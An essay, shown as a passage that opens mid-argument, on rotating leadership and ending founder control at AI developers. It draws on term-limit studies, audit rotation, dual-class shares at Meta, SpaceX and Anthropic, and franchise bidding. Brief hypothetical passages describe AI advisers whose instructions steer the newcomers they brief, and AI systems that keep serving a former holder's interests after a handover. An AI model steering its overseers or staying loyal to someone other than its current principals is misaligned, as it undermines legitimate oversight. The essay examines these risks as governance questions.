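The condition does not cover this, because it applies only to the person who is supposed to leave. A council of AI developers that rotated its chair would be safer if the next member took over automatically. It would also need to stop one member from gaining control of several votes, for example by supplying the computers that other members depended on.

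Israel tried rotation more recently, in 2020, when Benjamin Netanyahu and his rival Benny Gantz formed a government in which Netanyahu would be prime minister for eighteen months and Gantz would follow in November 2021. They wrote the arrangement into one of Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution. Under their agreement, Gantz would become prime minister if Netanyahu brought down the government early, unless it fell because parliament failed to pass a budget. Parliament missed the budget deadline in December 2020, which triggered an election, and Gantz never became prime minister. Netanyahu had more to lose than most prime ministers because he was on trial for corruption, which he denied, and could remain prime minister during the trial but could not have stayed on as an ordinary minister.

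Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid formed the next government in June 2021. Bennett went first, and Lapid was due to take over in August 2023. Their coalition lost its majority after a year. This time the agreement made Lapid caretaker prime minister if Bennett's side brought the government down, and he took over on 1 July 2022, more than a year early. He lost the election that November and served six months in all.

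Bennett also had less reason than Netanyahu to resist leaving. His party had won only seven of the 120 seats, so he had little chance of governing without Lapid, and he was not on trial. It is hard to know how much the better agreement mattered, but it did prevent Bennett's side from keeping him in office by breaking up the government before Lapid's turn.

Two governments that agreed to take turns running a joint AI project could copy that rule, so that if the first pulled out, the second would take over. The rule would work only if the first government could not keep the project's computers and model weights, just as Bennett could not keep control of the Israeli state after he left office.

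## What is lost when experienced people must leave

Even a smooth handover replaces someone who knows the job with someone who has to learn it. Alexander Hamilton gave this as one of several reasons not to limit a president's terms in *No. 72. The Same Subject Continued, and Re-Eligibility of the Executive Considered*, one of the *Federalist* essays that urged New Yorkers to accept the US constitution. The constitution, which Americans were still debating in 1788, set no limit on how many four-year terms a president could serve.

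### Hamilton's case and Jackson's answer

Hamilton expected forced departures to do harm in five ways. A president who had to leave no matter how well he governed would have less reason to govern well, and would avoid long projects that a hostile or less able successor might inherit. A greedy president would take what he could while in office, and an ambitious one might try to seize power. The country would lose the president's experience as soon as he had gained it. It might also have to change leaders during a war, when even an equally able newcomer would do worse. Policies would keep changing, because new leaders like to prove themselves by undoing their predecessor's work.

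Hamilton wanted a president to serve a term long enough for the public to see how his policies turned out, and then face a vote on whether to keep him. He thought the hope of winning that vote would make the president work hard. Musk can outvote everyone else at SpaceX, so this argument does not support a post like his. Owning much of the company gives him another reason to work hard, but a chief executive can make a company more valuable without treating the people who use its AI well.

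Andrew Jackson argued in his *First Annual Message to Congress* (1829) that the country lost more by keeping officials in office for a long time than it gained from their experience. He wanted to extend a law that limited some government appointments to four years. He thought the duties of public officers were, or could become, "so plain and simple that men of intelligence may readily qualify themselves", and that long-serving officials came to treat their posts as property and to tolerate conduct that would disgust a newcomer.

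Even Jackson did not think every job was simple. When he suggested barring members of Congress from presidential appointments, he thought judgeships, Cabinet posts and the most senior diplomatic posts should perhaps be exempt, because they needed the best talent and political experience.

Hamilton is closer to the truth about training an advanced AI model, which takes skills that few people have. Jackson is closer on some questions about its use, such as whether the police may use a system to follow people around a city. A sensible person could learn enough in a few weeks to decide that. Deciding whether a model is safe to release falls somewhere in between, because it depends both on technical tests and on how much risk the public should bear.

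Jackson said that duties could be made simple, and an organisation can simplify a post by changing what it asks of the holder. For example, technical staff could test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, and a newcomer could apply a fixed rule to the results. But somebody still has to write the rule, choose the tests, and notice dangers that the tests missed. Jackson's worry about habit applies however hard the job is. Someone who has released twenty models without a disaster may have stopped noticing risks that would alarm an outsider.

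### Governors in their last term

American states have tried different limits on their governors, so economists can test some of Hamilton's claims. In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) compared governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. They found that taxes and spending responded to the limit when a Democrat was in office. They also found that state income fell. But when they extended their data into the mid-1990s, the effect of the limits on taxes and spending had faded.

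*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers an explanation by comparing governors under different term limits. Fourteen states moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit between 1965 and 1992, so some of their first-term governors could run again and others could not. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of having another election to win. Comparing first-term and second-term governors who all had to leave shows the effect of having already won re-election. The table compares first-term governors who could run again, and second-term governors, with first-term governors who had to leave.

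| Outcome | First term, could run again | Second term, had to leave |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Cost of borrowing | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

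Governors did better both when they could run again and when voters had already reelected them, and the two effects were about the same size. This could explain why the earlier result faded. In the 1950s most governors who faced a limit were in their first term, so they could not run again and had not been reelected. As states changed their laws, more of the governors who faced a limit were in their second term, and their greater ability made up for their weaker incentive.

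Not everyone prefers lower taxes and spending, as Fowler (2024) points out in a review for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government. Growth is a better measure, but the effect of a second term on growth is uncertain. Alt and colleagues' estimate rose to 0.54 points and became marginally significant when they excluded governors in office when the law changed.

The results also do not show how much experience improves performance. Second-term governors may do better because they have learned the job or because voters have already removed the worst ones, and Alt and colleagues cannot separate these causes. Fowler lists how much politicians improve with experience as an unsettled question.

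### Why it matters who can dismiss the leader

Alt and colleagues use a simple model to show how elections help. In each term a leader either succeeds or fails. Incompetent leaders always fail, and competent ones who work hard always succeed. Competent ones who coast succeed with probability γ. A leader's chance of success is therefore

Pr(competent) × [Pr(works hard) + Pr(coasts) × γ].

Suppose half of all newcomers are competent, a competent leader who coasts succeeds with probability γ = 0.6, and everyone who can win another term thinks it is worth working for. A newcomer limited to one term coasts, so his chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A newcomer who can run again works hard, which raises his chance to 0.5. If he wins a second and final term, he coasts, but his chance is 0.6 because voters have already removed the incompetent leaders. With no limit, a re-elected leader keeps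 working hard and succeeds every time. This simplified version leaves out the model's small chance that a competent leader becomes ineffective.

By the same arithmetic, a leader whom nobody can remove has a 0.3 chance of success, the same as a newcomer with a single term, because he has no election to work for and nobody replaces him if he is incompetent. But a state with one-term governors gets a new one every four years, while a permanent leader stays for decades. In this example there is a 50% chance that he fails for as long as he stays.

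Real founders are probably better than this, because they have money at stake and most have shown some ability by building a company. But long service has advantages in the model because voters can end it. An AI developer would lose more from a fixed limit if an independent board already decided every few years whether to keep its chief executive than if nobody could dismiss him.

The possibility of another term can also make a leader harder to judge, because a politician who badly wants to stay may hide his real aims. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a term limit makes office less valuable, so politicians act more often on their own preferences, and voters can then remove those whose aims they don't share. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off.

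Leaders also tend to work on whatever the people judging them notice. List and Sturm found that elections strongly affected even governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000. Fowler gives the example of a politician who spends on airport security checks, which voters see, rather than on intelligence work, which may do more good. If investors decided whether the head of an AI developer got another term, he might put a popular new product ahead of protecting the model weights.

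### Who gains influence when legislators leave

Hamilton did not discuss who would gain power if experienced people had to leave. The 21 states that adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s provide some evidence. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. It found that the limits had almost no effect on what sort of people won seats, but that term-limited legislators paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. Governors and civil servants gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs lost it.

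*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews this and later research. In an extreme case of turnover, 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new in 1998, and 84% of its upper house were new in 2001. Legislators with term limits knew less about the issues and about how the legislature worked, and they oversaw government agencies less closely. Much of this evidence comes from legislators' and observers' opinions about who had influence rather than from direct measurement, but budget records also showed that legislatures had become less independent of governors.

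The effect on lobbyists was more mixed. Newcomers needed lobbyists' information but were more suspicious of it, and lobbyists could no longer rely on old friendships with powerful members. The Cato Institute, a think tank that supports term limits, counts this disruption as a benefit.

It is less clear that the public got worse laws. Niemi and Rulison found no consistent difference in the quality of policy between states with and without limits. In California, bills became broader and more complex after the limits took effect, perhaps because legislators relied more on their staff to draft them. Legislatures also set up training programmes and hired more experienced staff. If staff kept up the quality of the laws, they did so by taking over some of the legislators' work.

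Fowler is more critical. He reports that Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) compared the same state legislators when they could and could not run again. In their final terms, the legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes.

Most of these limits were eight years, and the shortest was six. If legislators lost influence with that long to learn, members of a council that oversaw AI developers for two years at a time would probably lose more. The developers would gain most, because their executives would know far more than each new group of overseers.

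Rotating the chief executive of a developer might do less harm. Niemi and Rulison think that term limits disrupt executives less than legislators, because executives have their own staff and usually arrive with more experience. They also warn that people may cooperate less with an executive who is about to leave. Engineers who disliked a chief executive's instructions could work slowly and wait for a successor.

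### Chief executives and the pace of change

Fowler asks whether a company would gain from having to dismiss a successful chief executive. It would not if he was going to stay successful, but a long-serving chief executive can also fall behind.

*How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (Henderson, Miller and Hambrick, 2006) compared branded food companies, in a fairly stable industry, with computer companies, in a fast-changing one. The food companies did better the longer their chief executives stayed, and declined only under the few who stayed more than ten to fifteen years. The computer companies did best when their chief executives were new, and then their performance fell steadily, probably because the executives' ideas went out of date faster than they could learn new ones.

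AI developers are more like computer companies than food companies. But the computer companies' boards could pick experienced successors when they thought it was time, so the study does not show that a fixed limit would help, or that a newcomer chosen by lot would have done as well.

Rotation loses less knowledge when a field changes quickly. Suppose the head of a developer learns one unit of useful knowledge a year, and half of what he already knows goes out of date each year. He has 1 unit after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and he never quite reaches 2. Replacing him after four years instead of ten therefore loses very little knowledge. If nothing went out of date, he would have 4 units after four years and 10 after ten.

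Much is still lost in the first year, because a newcomer has much less experience than the person he replaces. When releases come quickly, he may have to decide on a major one before he understands the last. If he needs six months to learn the job, he spends half of a one-year term learning but only an eighth of a four-year term. Both calculations support terms of several years, with enough overlap that someone experienced is always there, as on Venice's board of savi.

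Some experience goes out of date more slowly. A leader who has been through a serious security breach knows which colleagues stay calm and which reports to distrust. Hamilton's warning about changing leaders in a crisis applies to this kind of experience even when the technology is completely new.

### Auditors who expect a successor

An outside audit firm checks a company's accounts, and one of the firm's partners takes responsibility for the work. China makes these partners hand over each client after five years, or sooner if the company has just sold shares to the public. Opponents say this wastes the partner's knowledge of the client. Lennox, Wu and Zhang could test this claim in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* because China also requires audit firms to report the earnings each company claimed before the audit, so the records show when an auditor made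 a company correct its figures.

The study covered 6,341 annual audits between 2006 and 2010, according to a summary by CUHK Business School, part of Zhang's own university. Partners were more likely to demand a correction in their last year before a forced handover, and their successors were more likely to demand one in their first year. The departing partners seem to have demanded corrections because they knew that someone else would soon examine the accounts.

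This is the opposite of what Hamilton expected from people about to leave, and of what governors did. The reason is probably that an audit partner's mistakes are easier to discover after he leaves the role. He stays at the firm, where colleagues will hear about anything his successor finds. The successor is likely to spot a mistake because he is also a trained auditor and looks at the same company's books. A governor's lack of effort in his last year is often harder to detect.

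Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audits improved for three years after a mandatory change of audit partner. But they found no improvement in provinces with more developed legal systems, or where a few large firms did most of the auditing. This is a reason for caution about rotation in AI, where few people and organisations can test the most advanced models.

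Letting people return can also undo some of the benefit of rotation. In China an audit partner can take back a client after a two-year waiting period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who returned treated their old clients more favourably. Companies that had to make larger corrections just before the waiting period ended were also more likely to get their old partner back, possibly because they wanted someone less strict.

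The people who test AI models for safety could rotate in much the same way. The lead tester at each developer could move to a different developer every few years, and their replacement could rerun some of the old tests. Testers would not have to learn a new profession, and any who ignored a warning sign would expect their replacement to find it. Developers should have no say in choosing the replacement, because they might ask for the most lenient tester.

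### What could rotate at an AI developer

Most technical staff at an AI developer do not need to rotate. An engineer can keep the computers running or make training cheaper for twenty years without deciding what the system is for. The case for rotation applies to the people who decide a model's aims, who gets access to it, and when to release it. If only those people rotate, the developer loses much less expertise.

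In practice the two jobs overlap. If a new head decides that a model should be politically neutral, someone has to write thousands of examples of neutral answers, and that person will settle most of what neutrality means. An engineer who writes the examples under four heads in a row may have more influence over the model's politics than any of those heads. Athens had a similar problem with its long-serving generals.

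It would help if technical staff had to write down the choices that involve values and send them to the rotating head. They could show him fifty difficult questions with two possible answers each, and he could choose without knowing how to train a model. He could not do this for every choice, so he would depend on staff to pick the ones that mattered. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the choices they left out.

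### Advice from AI systems

An AI adviser could help a newcomer learn the job faster. It could explain a test result in plain language, find out why a predecessor had refused a customer, and answer basic questions the newcomer might be embarrassed to ask a colleague. If it worked well, Jackson's claim about simple duties would be true of more jobs, and experience would be less of an advantage.

But legislators who faced term limits also had plenty of help, and influence moved towards the people who knew more. An AI adviser's answers depend on who trained it, who wrote its instructions and who chose the documents it can read. Suppose the permanent staff of an oversight council instruct its adviser to treat the developer's safety tests as reliable. Every new member would get the same reassuring briefing, and none would have served long enough to remember when those tests had missed something.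 It would be worse if the council relied on the developer's own model, like the government council in Hadshar's example.

An experiment could help show whether newcomers were learning from an adviser or just obeying it. Several groups of newcomers would make the same past release decision again, each with an adviser configured by different people, except for one group with no adviser. If the advised groups understood the evidence better than the group without an adviser but still disagreed for reasons of their own, the advice would be helping them learn. If each group's decision matched its adviser's instructions, the people who wrote the instructions would be making the decision.

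A council could protect itself by consulting AI advisers from competing developers, and by requiring its members to approve any change to an adviser's instructions. The approval requirement would only work if some members understood what a change would do, so the council would still need a few experienced people. If the advice became so good that members nearly always followed it, rotating them would make little difference, and the people who configured the advisers would need term limits more than the members did.

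## Control that comes from owning shares

Rotating the people around a founder achieves little if he has enough votes to choose all of them. James Harrington, an English political writer, worried about a similar problem in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), his plan for a republic in a thinly disguised England. He wanted England to rotate its offices, as Venice did. Senators would serve for three years, a third of them would leave each year, and none could return until he had been out of office for as long as he had served.

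Harrington thought rotation would not last unless many people owned land. He believed that power followed property because an army will obey whoever can feed it. A man who owned three quarters of the land would be an absolute ruler, and a few nobles who owned that much would share power with a king. Only a country where the people owned most of the land could stay a republic. He therefore proposed that nobody could acquire land that brought in more than £2,000 a year, and that owners of larger estates must divide them among their sons. He estimated that all the land in the country brought in about £10 million a year, so at least 5,000 people would always own it.

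Harrington trusted money less than land as a basis for power because money is easily gained and lost, but he accepted that it might matter as much as land in trading places such as Holland and Genoa. Shares in an AI developer differ from both because a company can give some shares more votes than others, which lets its founders keep control while owning a fairly small part of the company.

Limiting how much people own would not remove Anthropic's founders from control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven owns about 3.2% of the company's ordinary shares after the sale to the public, or about 22% together. Their voting majority comes from their special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote but, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), no right to any money. They would keep that majority even if a law like Harrington's took away all their ordinary shares.

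### Ten votes a share

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten of them, with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining ninety, with one vote each. He has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. In general, if he owns a fraction s of the shares and each of his carries k votes, his share of the votes is

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If a shareholder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he keeps a majority of the votes as long as he owns more than one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. With twenty votes a share, he needs only about 4.8%.

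Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is much like this example. In 2025 he owned between 13% and 14% of the shares, nearly all of them with ten votes each, so the formula gives him 60% to 62% of the votes. Renta (2025) puts his voting power at over 60% in *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform.

A founder's share of the votes normally shrinks as the company issues new shares to pay staff or buy other businesses. Google avoided this in 2014 by creating shares with no votes. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017, days before a trial over it, and a newer Meta reorganisation to preserve Zuckerberg's control now faces a challenge in a Delaware court (The Legal 500, *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, 2026). Anthropic's founders avoid this dilution because their special share carries 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company sells (Popular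 AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

Musk could sell most of his stake in SpaceX and still choose most of its directors. He held 85.1% of the votes through 12.3% of the ordinary shares and 93.6% of the super-voting ones, according to investingLive (2026). These figures imply that he owned about half of all the shares, though the pension officials' letter reported by Fortune put his stake at 42%. Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, his right to elect a majority of the board depends only on holding most of the super-voting shares, and other people held 6.4% of them. If the super-voting shares he sold became ordinary ones, as they usually do, and the other holders kept theirs, he could choose most of the directors while owning only about 3% of the company.

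### Who can remove whom

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What would end this control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Directors he elects, and he is the chief executive | Selling too many of his shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Directors they elect | Selling too many of their shares |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Directors the foundation appoints | A change to its agreement with state attorneys general |
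| Anthropic | A trust for most seats, the founders for the rest | The board | For the founders' share, the departure of five of the seven |
| SpaceX | Musk | Only Musk, through his super-voting shares | Losing his majority of the super-voting shares |

At Alphabet, which owns Google, the Google founders Page and Brin elect the directors, while Sundar Pichai is chief executive. A term limit for chief executives might put SpaceX in the same position.

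OpenAI has no controlling shareholder. When it reorganised in October 2025, its foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time nearly all of them also sat on the company board they were supervising.

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He had no super-voting shares to protect him, but investors put pressure on the board, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

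A fixed term might have caused less of a fight, because nobody has to accuse a chief executive of anything when his term ends. Staff would also have had years to get used to the idea of his leaving. But a term limit would not have stopped them from threatening to follow him to another company, so the board would still have needed a successor the staff were willing to work for.

OpenAI's foundation might lose its power if the company sells shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a sale but had not decided when. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who expected OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure kept the share price down.

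### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic started trading on 19 November 2026, so it is now the main test of whether outsiders can oversee a developer whose founders keep most of the general vote. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust at first elected one of five directors, then two, and eventually three.

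Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that other rules may govern who can serve, but the trust agreement was not public in early October. Anthropic had not announced any limit on the number of terms.

In practice the trustees have changed often. Two of the five founding trustees had left by the spring of 2024. Anthropic later announced that two more, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, was joining. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. This is fast turnover for a body with no known limit on how long members can serve, but since the trustees choose their own successors, they could keep choosing people who think as they do.

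NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the published documents give the trustees no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees also don't set strategy or run the company. To remove Amodei, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors with others who agreed.

Their majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the committee refused every nominee, the trust and the other shareholders, led by the founders, would each have three directors.

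Something like this happened before the listing. A director resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. So for five months, the person the board was supposed to oversee could decide any vote on which it split evenly. Any scheme that regularly empties seats needs a rule for filling them on time, such as having an alternate take over automatically.

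*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. This makes it harder for the founders to act alone, but the OpenAI revolt suggests that staff may side with their leaders against outsiders.

If the founders disagree about how to use their special share, each continuing founder has one vote on the matter, according to Financial Express. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, Popular AI reports. A split among the founders could therefore give public shareholders real influence even if no founder leaves.

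Anthropic has also planned for the time after most founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. This is close to Harrington's senate, except that the report doesn't mention any requirement for directors to spend time out before returning. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect all their directors every year instead.

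### An end date for extra votes

A sunset clause ends super-voting rights on a set date or after a set event by converting each super-voting share into an ordinary share. The founder in the earlier example would go from 53% of the votes to 10%, but he would still own 10% of the company. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, listed in 2011 with a sunset clause, and its extra votes ended five years later.

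A sunset acts as a term limit on someone who controls a company through such shares, without taking away his wealth. How much control he loses depends on how much of the company he owns.

| Controller | Approximate votes now | Approximate votes if shares were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 61% | 13–14% |
| The seven founders at Anthropic, voting together | 61% | 22% |
| Musk at SpaceX | 85% | 50% |

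The Anthropic figure adds the votes on the founders' ordinary shares to the 50.1% on their special share. Musk would lose little control, because someone with half the votes can win nearly every election. To reduce his control, a law would also need something closer to Harrington's limit, such as a cap on the votes any one person could cast.

Bebchuk, the Harvard professor who commented on Musk's power at SpaceX, and Kobi Kastiel make the best-known case for sunsets in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but think this advantage tends to fade as markets change and he ages. He can also sell shares while keeping control, so he bears less and less of the cost of his own mistakes. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties,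 while a lawsuit challenged his mental capacity.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders rarely give up extra votes voluntarily. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $100 billion, and giving up his extra votes would raise its value to $110 billion. His shares would gain $1 billion. If being in charge is worth $2 billion to him, he will refuse, even though the other shareholders would gain $9 billion. Control over advanced AI could be worth much more to a founder than control over a media company, which would make him even less likely to give it up.

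They propose limiting the founder's control to, say, ten years. Only shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend it. This resembles the arrangement Hamilton wanted for presidents.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared companies that had unequal votes with similar companies that did not. Investors valued those with unequal votes more highly when they listed, but on average the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent extra votes were worth markedly less than those with sunset provisions, which end the extra votes. Founders who accept a sunset may differ in other ways, so these comparisons do not show that permanent control caused the difference.

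Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe in a project for reasons he cannot prove to investors, and control stops them from ending it too soon. If he is right, all shareholders benefit. For example, Meta listed in May 2012, so a ten-year sunset on Zuckerberg's control would have arrived in 2022, when the share price fell by almost two thirds and many investors objected to his spending on virtual reality. The price nearly tripled in 2023, so shareholders who had voted to end his control at the low point might have regretted it.

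In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to ending a founder's control on a fixed date, because nobody can know in advance whether he will be past his best after seven years or twenty. They prefer sunsets tied to events, such as his leaving or selling most of his shares. The Anthropic founders' share already has a condition like this. But events that a founder can avoid make a poor term limit, because he can keep control for as long as he is willing to stay.

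All this evidence is about what shares are worth. Someone who is subject to an AI system but owns no shares could be worse off under a founder who made investors rich. A sunset would transfer control from the founder to other shareholders, who vote according to how much they own, and large investment funds would have many of those votes. This might make the company's leaders easier to dismiss, but most people, including anyone without shares, would still have no say over them.

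### Posts that can rotate while the owner stays

Some countries already rotate some of the directors at companies whose controlling owners they cannot remove. Israeli law requires many listed companies to have at least two external directors, who generally need the support of most of the voting shareholders unconnected to the controlling owner. They serve three-year terms, normally for no more than nine years. The owner keeps his shares and still elects the rest of the board, but has much less control over who fills these seats or when they become vacant.

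Governments could apply the same idea to AI developers. If users, employees or a public body appointed some board members for a single fixed term, those directors would not need the founder's approval to keep their seats. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a reason to doubt that a director is still independent. At a controlled company, the more basic reason for doubt is usually that the owner chose the director.

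The United States and the EU also require auditors to rotate. American companies must change the partner who leads their audit every five years, and EU rules generally make large companies change their audit firm after ten years. These laws do not change who owns the company. But auditors check accounts against widely known rules, while there is less agreement about how to tell whether an AI model is safe. A new safety tester might disagree with the last one because they used different methods, and the developer could dismiss the disagreement as a matter of taste.

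Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the developer and check its safety work. They could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they would also work alongside the people they were checking. After several years, they might come to see problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. Two-year postings, staggered like those on Venice's board of savi, would reduce both risks. Former evaluators would also have to wait before taking a job at the developer.

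Evaluators have no vote on the board, so if one finds that a model is dangerous, someone else has to stop its release. At Anthropic, the trustees could ask the directors to act and could remove any who refused. At SpaceX, the board would be made up of people Musk had chosen, so an evaluator would need a regulator to turn to instead.

### Proposals for AI companies and international projects

Few people seem to have proposed rotation or term limits specifically for those who run AI companies. The closest proposals apply to companies in general. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, wants newly listed companies whose shares carry unequal votes to equalize them within seven years, and in 2018 it asked the stock exchanges to require this. If the exchanges had agreed, companies like SpaceX and Anthropic would have had to accept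 this limit to list there.

Writers who want governments to build advanced AI together often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaders of both serve fixed terms, five years at CERN and four at the agency, though the agency does not cap the number of terms. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve three-year terms, but the panel only gives advice. Discussions of a joint AI project usually focus more on which countries would belong and how they would vote than on how long anyone would run it.

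An international AI project would start without a founder whose shares gave them control. Its members could set strict limits on the leader's power before anyone held the post, as the Venetians did between doges. Governments could also own the AI systems and hire a company to operate them for a fixed period.

### Property, investment and relocation

Shareholders with extra votes would object that a law ending those votes took away something they had paid for. Founders often accept a lower share price in return for control, and investors buy knowing who will be in charge. Anthropic disclosed its founders' special share before it sold any stock to the public. Legal 500 notes that the first draft of Anthropic's filing had no such share, and that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, ended up in court when they tried to increase their control seven years after listing. Settling who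 controls a company before outsiders invest is fairer than changing it later, whether the change adds votes or removes them.

The objection is much weaker for companies that have not yet listed, because a founder who dislikes the rule does not have to sell shares to the public. For decades, until the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies whose shares had unequal votes. The SEC tried to limit unequal votes, but a federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had not given it that power. A sunset rule would therefore have to come from the exchanges, Congress or the states. For existing companies, a government could give ten years' notice, or pay compensation if the courts required it.

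Founders might also start fewer companies if they knew they would lose control, though a distant limit should not discourage them much. Suppose a founder values every year of control equally, except that each year of delay makes a benefit worth a tenth less to him. The years after the tenth then make up about 35% of the total value of permanent control, and those after the seventh about 48%. If he expects AI to become far more powerful later, he would value the later years more and the limit would discourage him more, but the public also has the most reason to want a limit in those years. A founder who knew when his control would end could also rush to finish risky projects before then.

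Companies can relocate, which is a serious obstacle for any single American state that wants to impose sunsets. Renta describes how Delaware changed its company law in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate elsewhere. The change made it easier for insiders with a conflict of interest to avoid scrutiny. Musk moved SpaceX and Tesla to Texas, which then let companies block most shareholder lawsuits against insiders. Moving a company's legal home takes some paperwork and a vote that the founder may control, and employees don't have to move. If Delaware imposed sunsets on its own, some AI companies would probably leave.

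A rule for companies that list on American exchanges would be harder to avoid, although developers could stay private. Renta complains that federal regulators have made staying private easier. A rule for anyone selling advanced AI in a large market would be harder still to escape, because a developer that moved its legal home would also have to give up its customers in that market. In 2024 Congress used this kind of pressure on TikTok, which could stay in the United States only if its Chinese parent company gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 against a free-speech challenge, without deciding whether the owners deserved compensation. Congress acted out of fear of foreign control, and it might be much less willing to make an American founder give up his votes.

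## What has to change hands at a handover

Under the 2024 TikTok law, a company that bought TikTok had to stop cooperating with the app's old Chinese parent on the algorithm that picks videos for users, and could not agree to share data with the parent. A buyer that relied on the old parent for the algorithm would not have controlled TikTok, even though it owned the app.

The next head of an AI developer could end up in the same position. A successor needs at least six things to take over fully, and the predecessor could keep part of each.

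| What the successor needs | What could stay with the predecessor |
|---|---|
| Legal authority to give orders | Enough votes to replace the successor, or a claim that the handover was invalid |
| Staff who know the work | The loyalty of senior people, who might follow him to another company |
| Computers | Data centres, or rental contracts, in the name of another company he owns |
| Access rights, such as passwords and digital keys | Accounts that nobody remembered to close |
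| The model weights | A second copy |
| AI systems that act for the new holder | Systems that still put his interests first |

Legal authority helps with the rest, since a court can order a predecessor to give up a data centre. But a successor can't ask a court for the return of a copy he doesn't know exists.

### Bidding for the right to operate

Cities have long had to decide how to replace a company that runs a public service. Two sets of water pipes under every street would be a waste, so one company usually serves everyone and can overcharge them. Governments often respond by regulating its prices. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a city could instead grant the right to serve it, called a franchise, to whichever company offered to charge the lowest price (Crocker and Masten, 1996, *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*). In 1859 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick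 had proposed much the same for water, gas, railways and burials. A government that owned an advanced AI system could use this method to choose a company to run it for five years, and then hold another auction.

The economist Oliver Williamson was much less optimistic in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976). One of his main points was that the second auction differs from the first because the operator already has the equipment, and its staff know things about the system that outsiders don't. A rival has to build its own equipment or buy the operator's, and the two companies will probably disagree about what used cables in the ground are worth. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that will change in fifteen years, so the city also ends up negotiating with a company it can't easily replace.

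Oakland, California, had these problems after it invited bids for a cable television system in 1970. It chose the company that offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service and left the prices of other services to be settled later. The contract let the city claim damages and end the agreement if the company missed its deadlines. Oakland and the company soon disagreed about prices, quality and delays, but the city never took over the equipment to give it to another operator.

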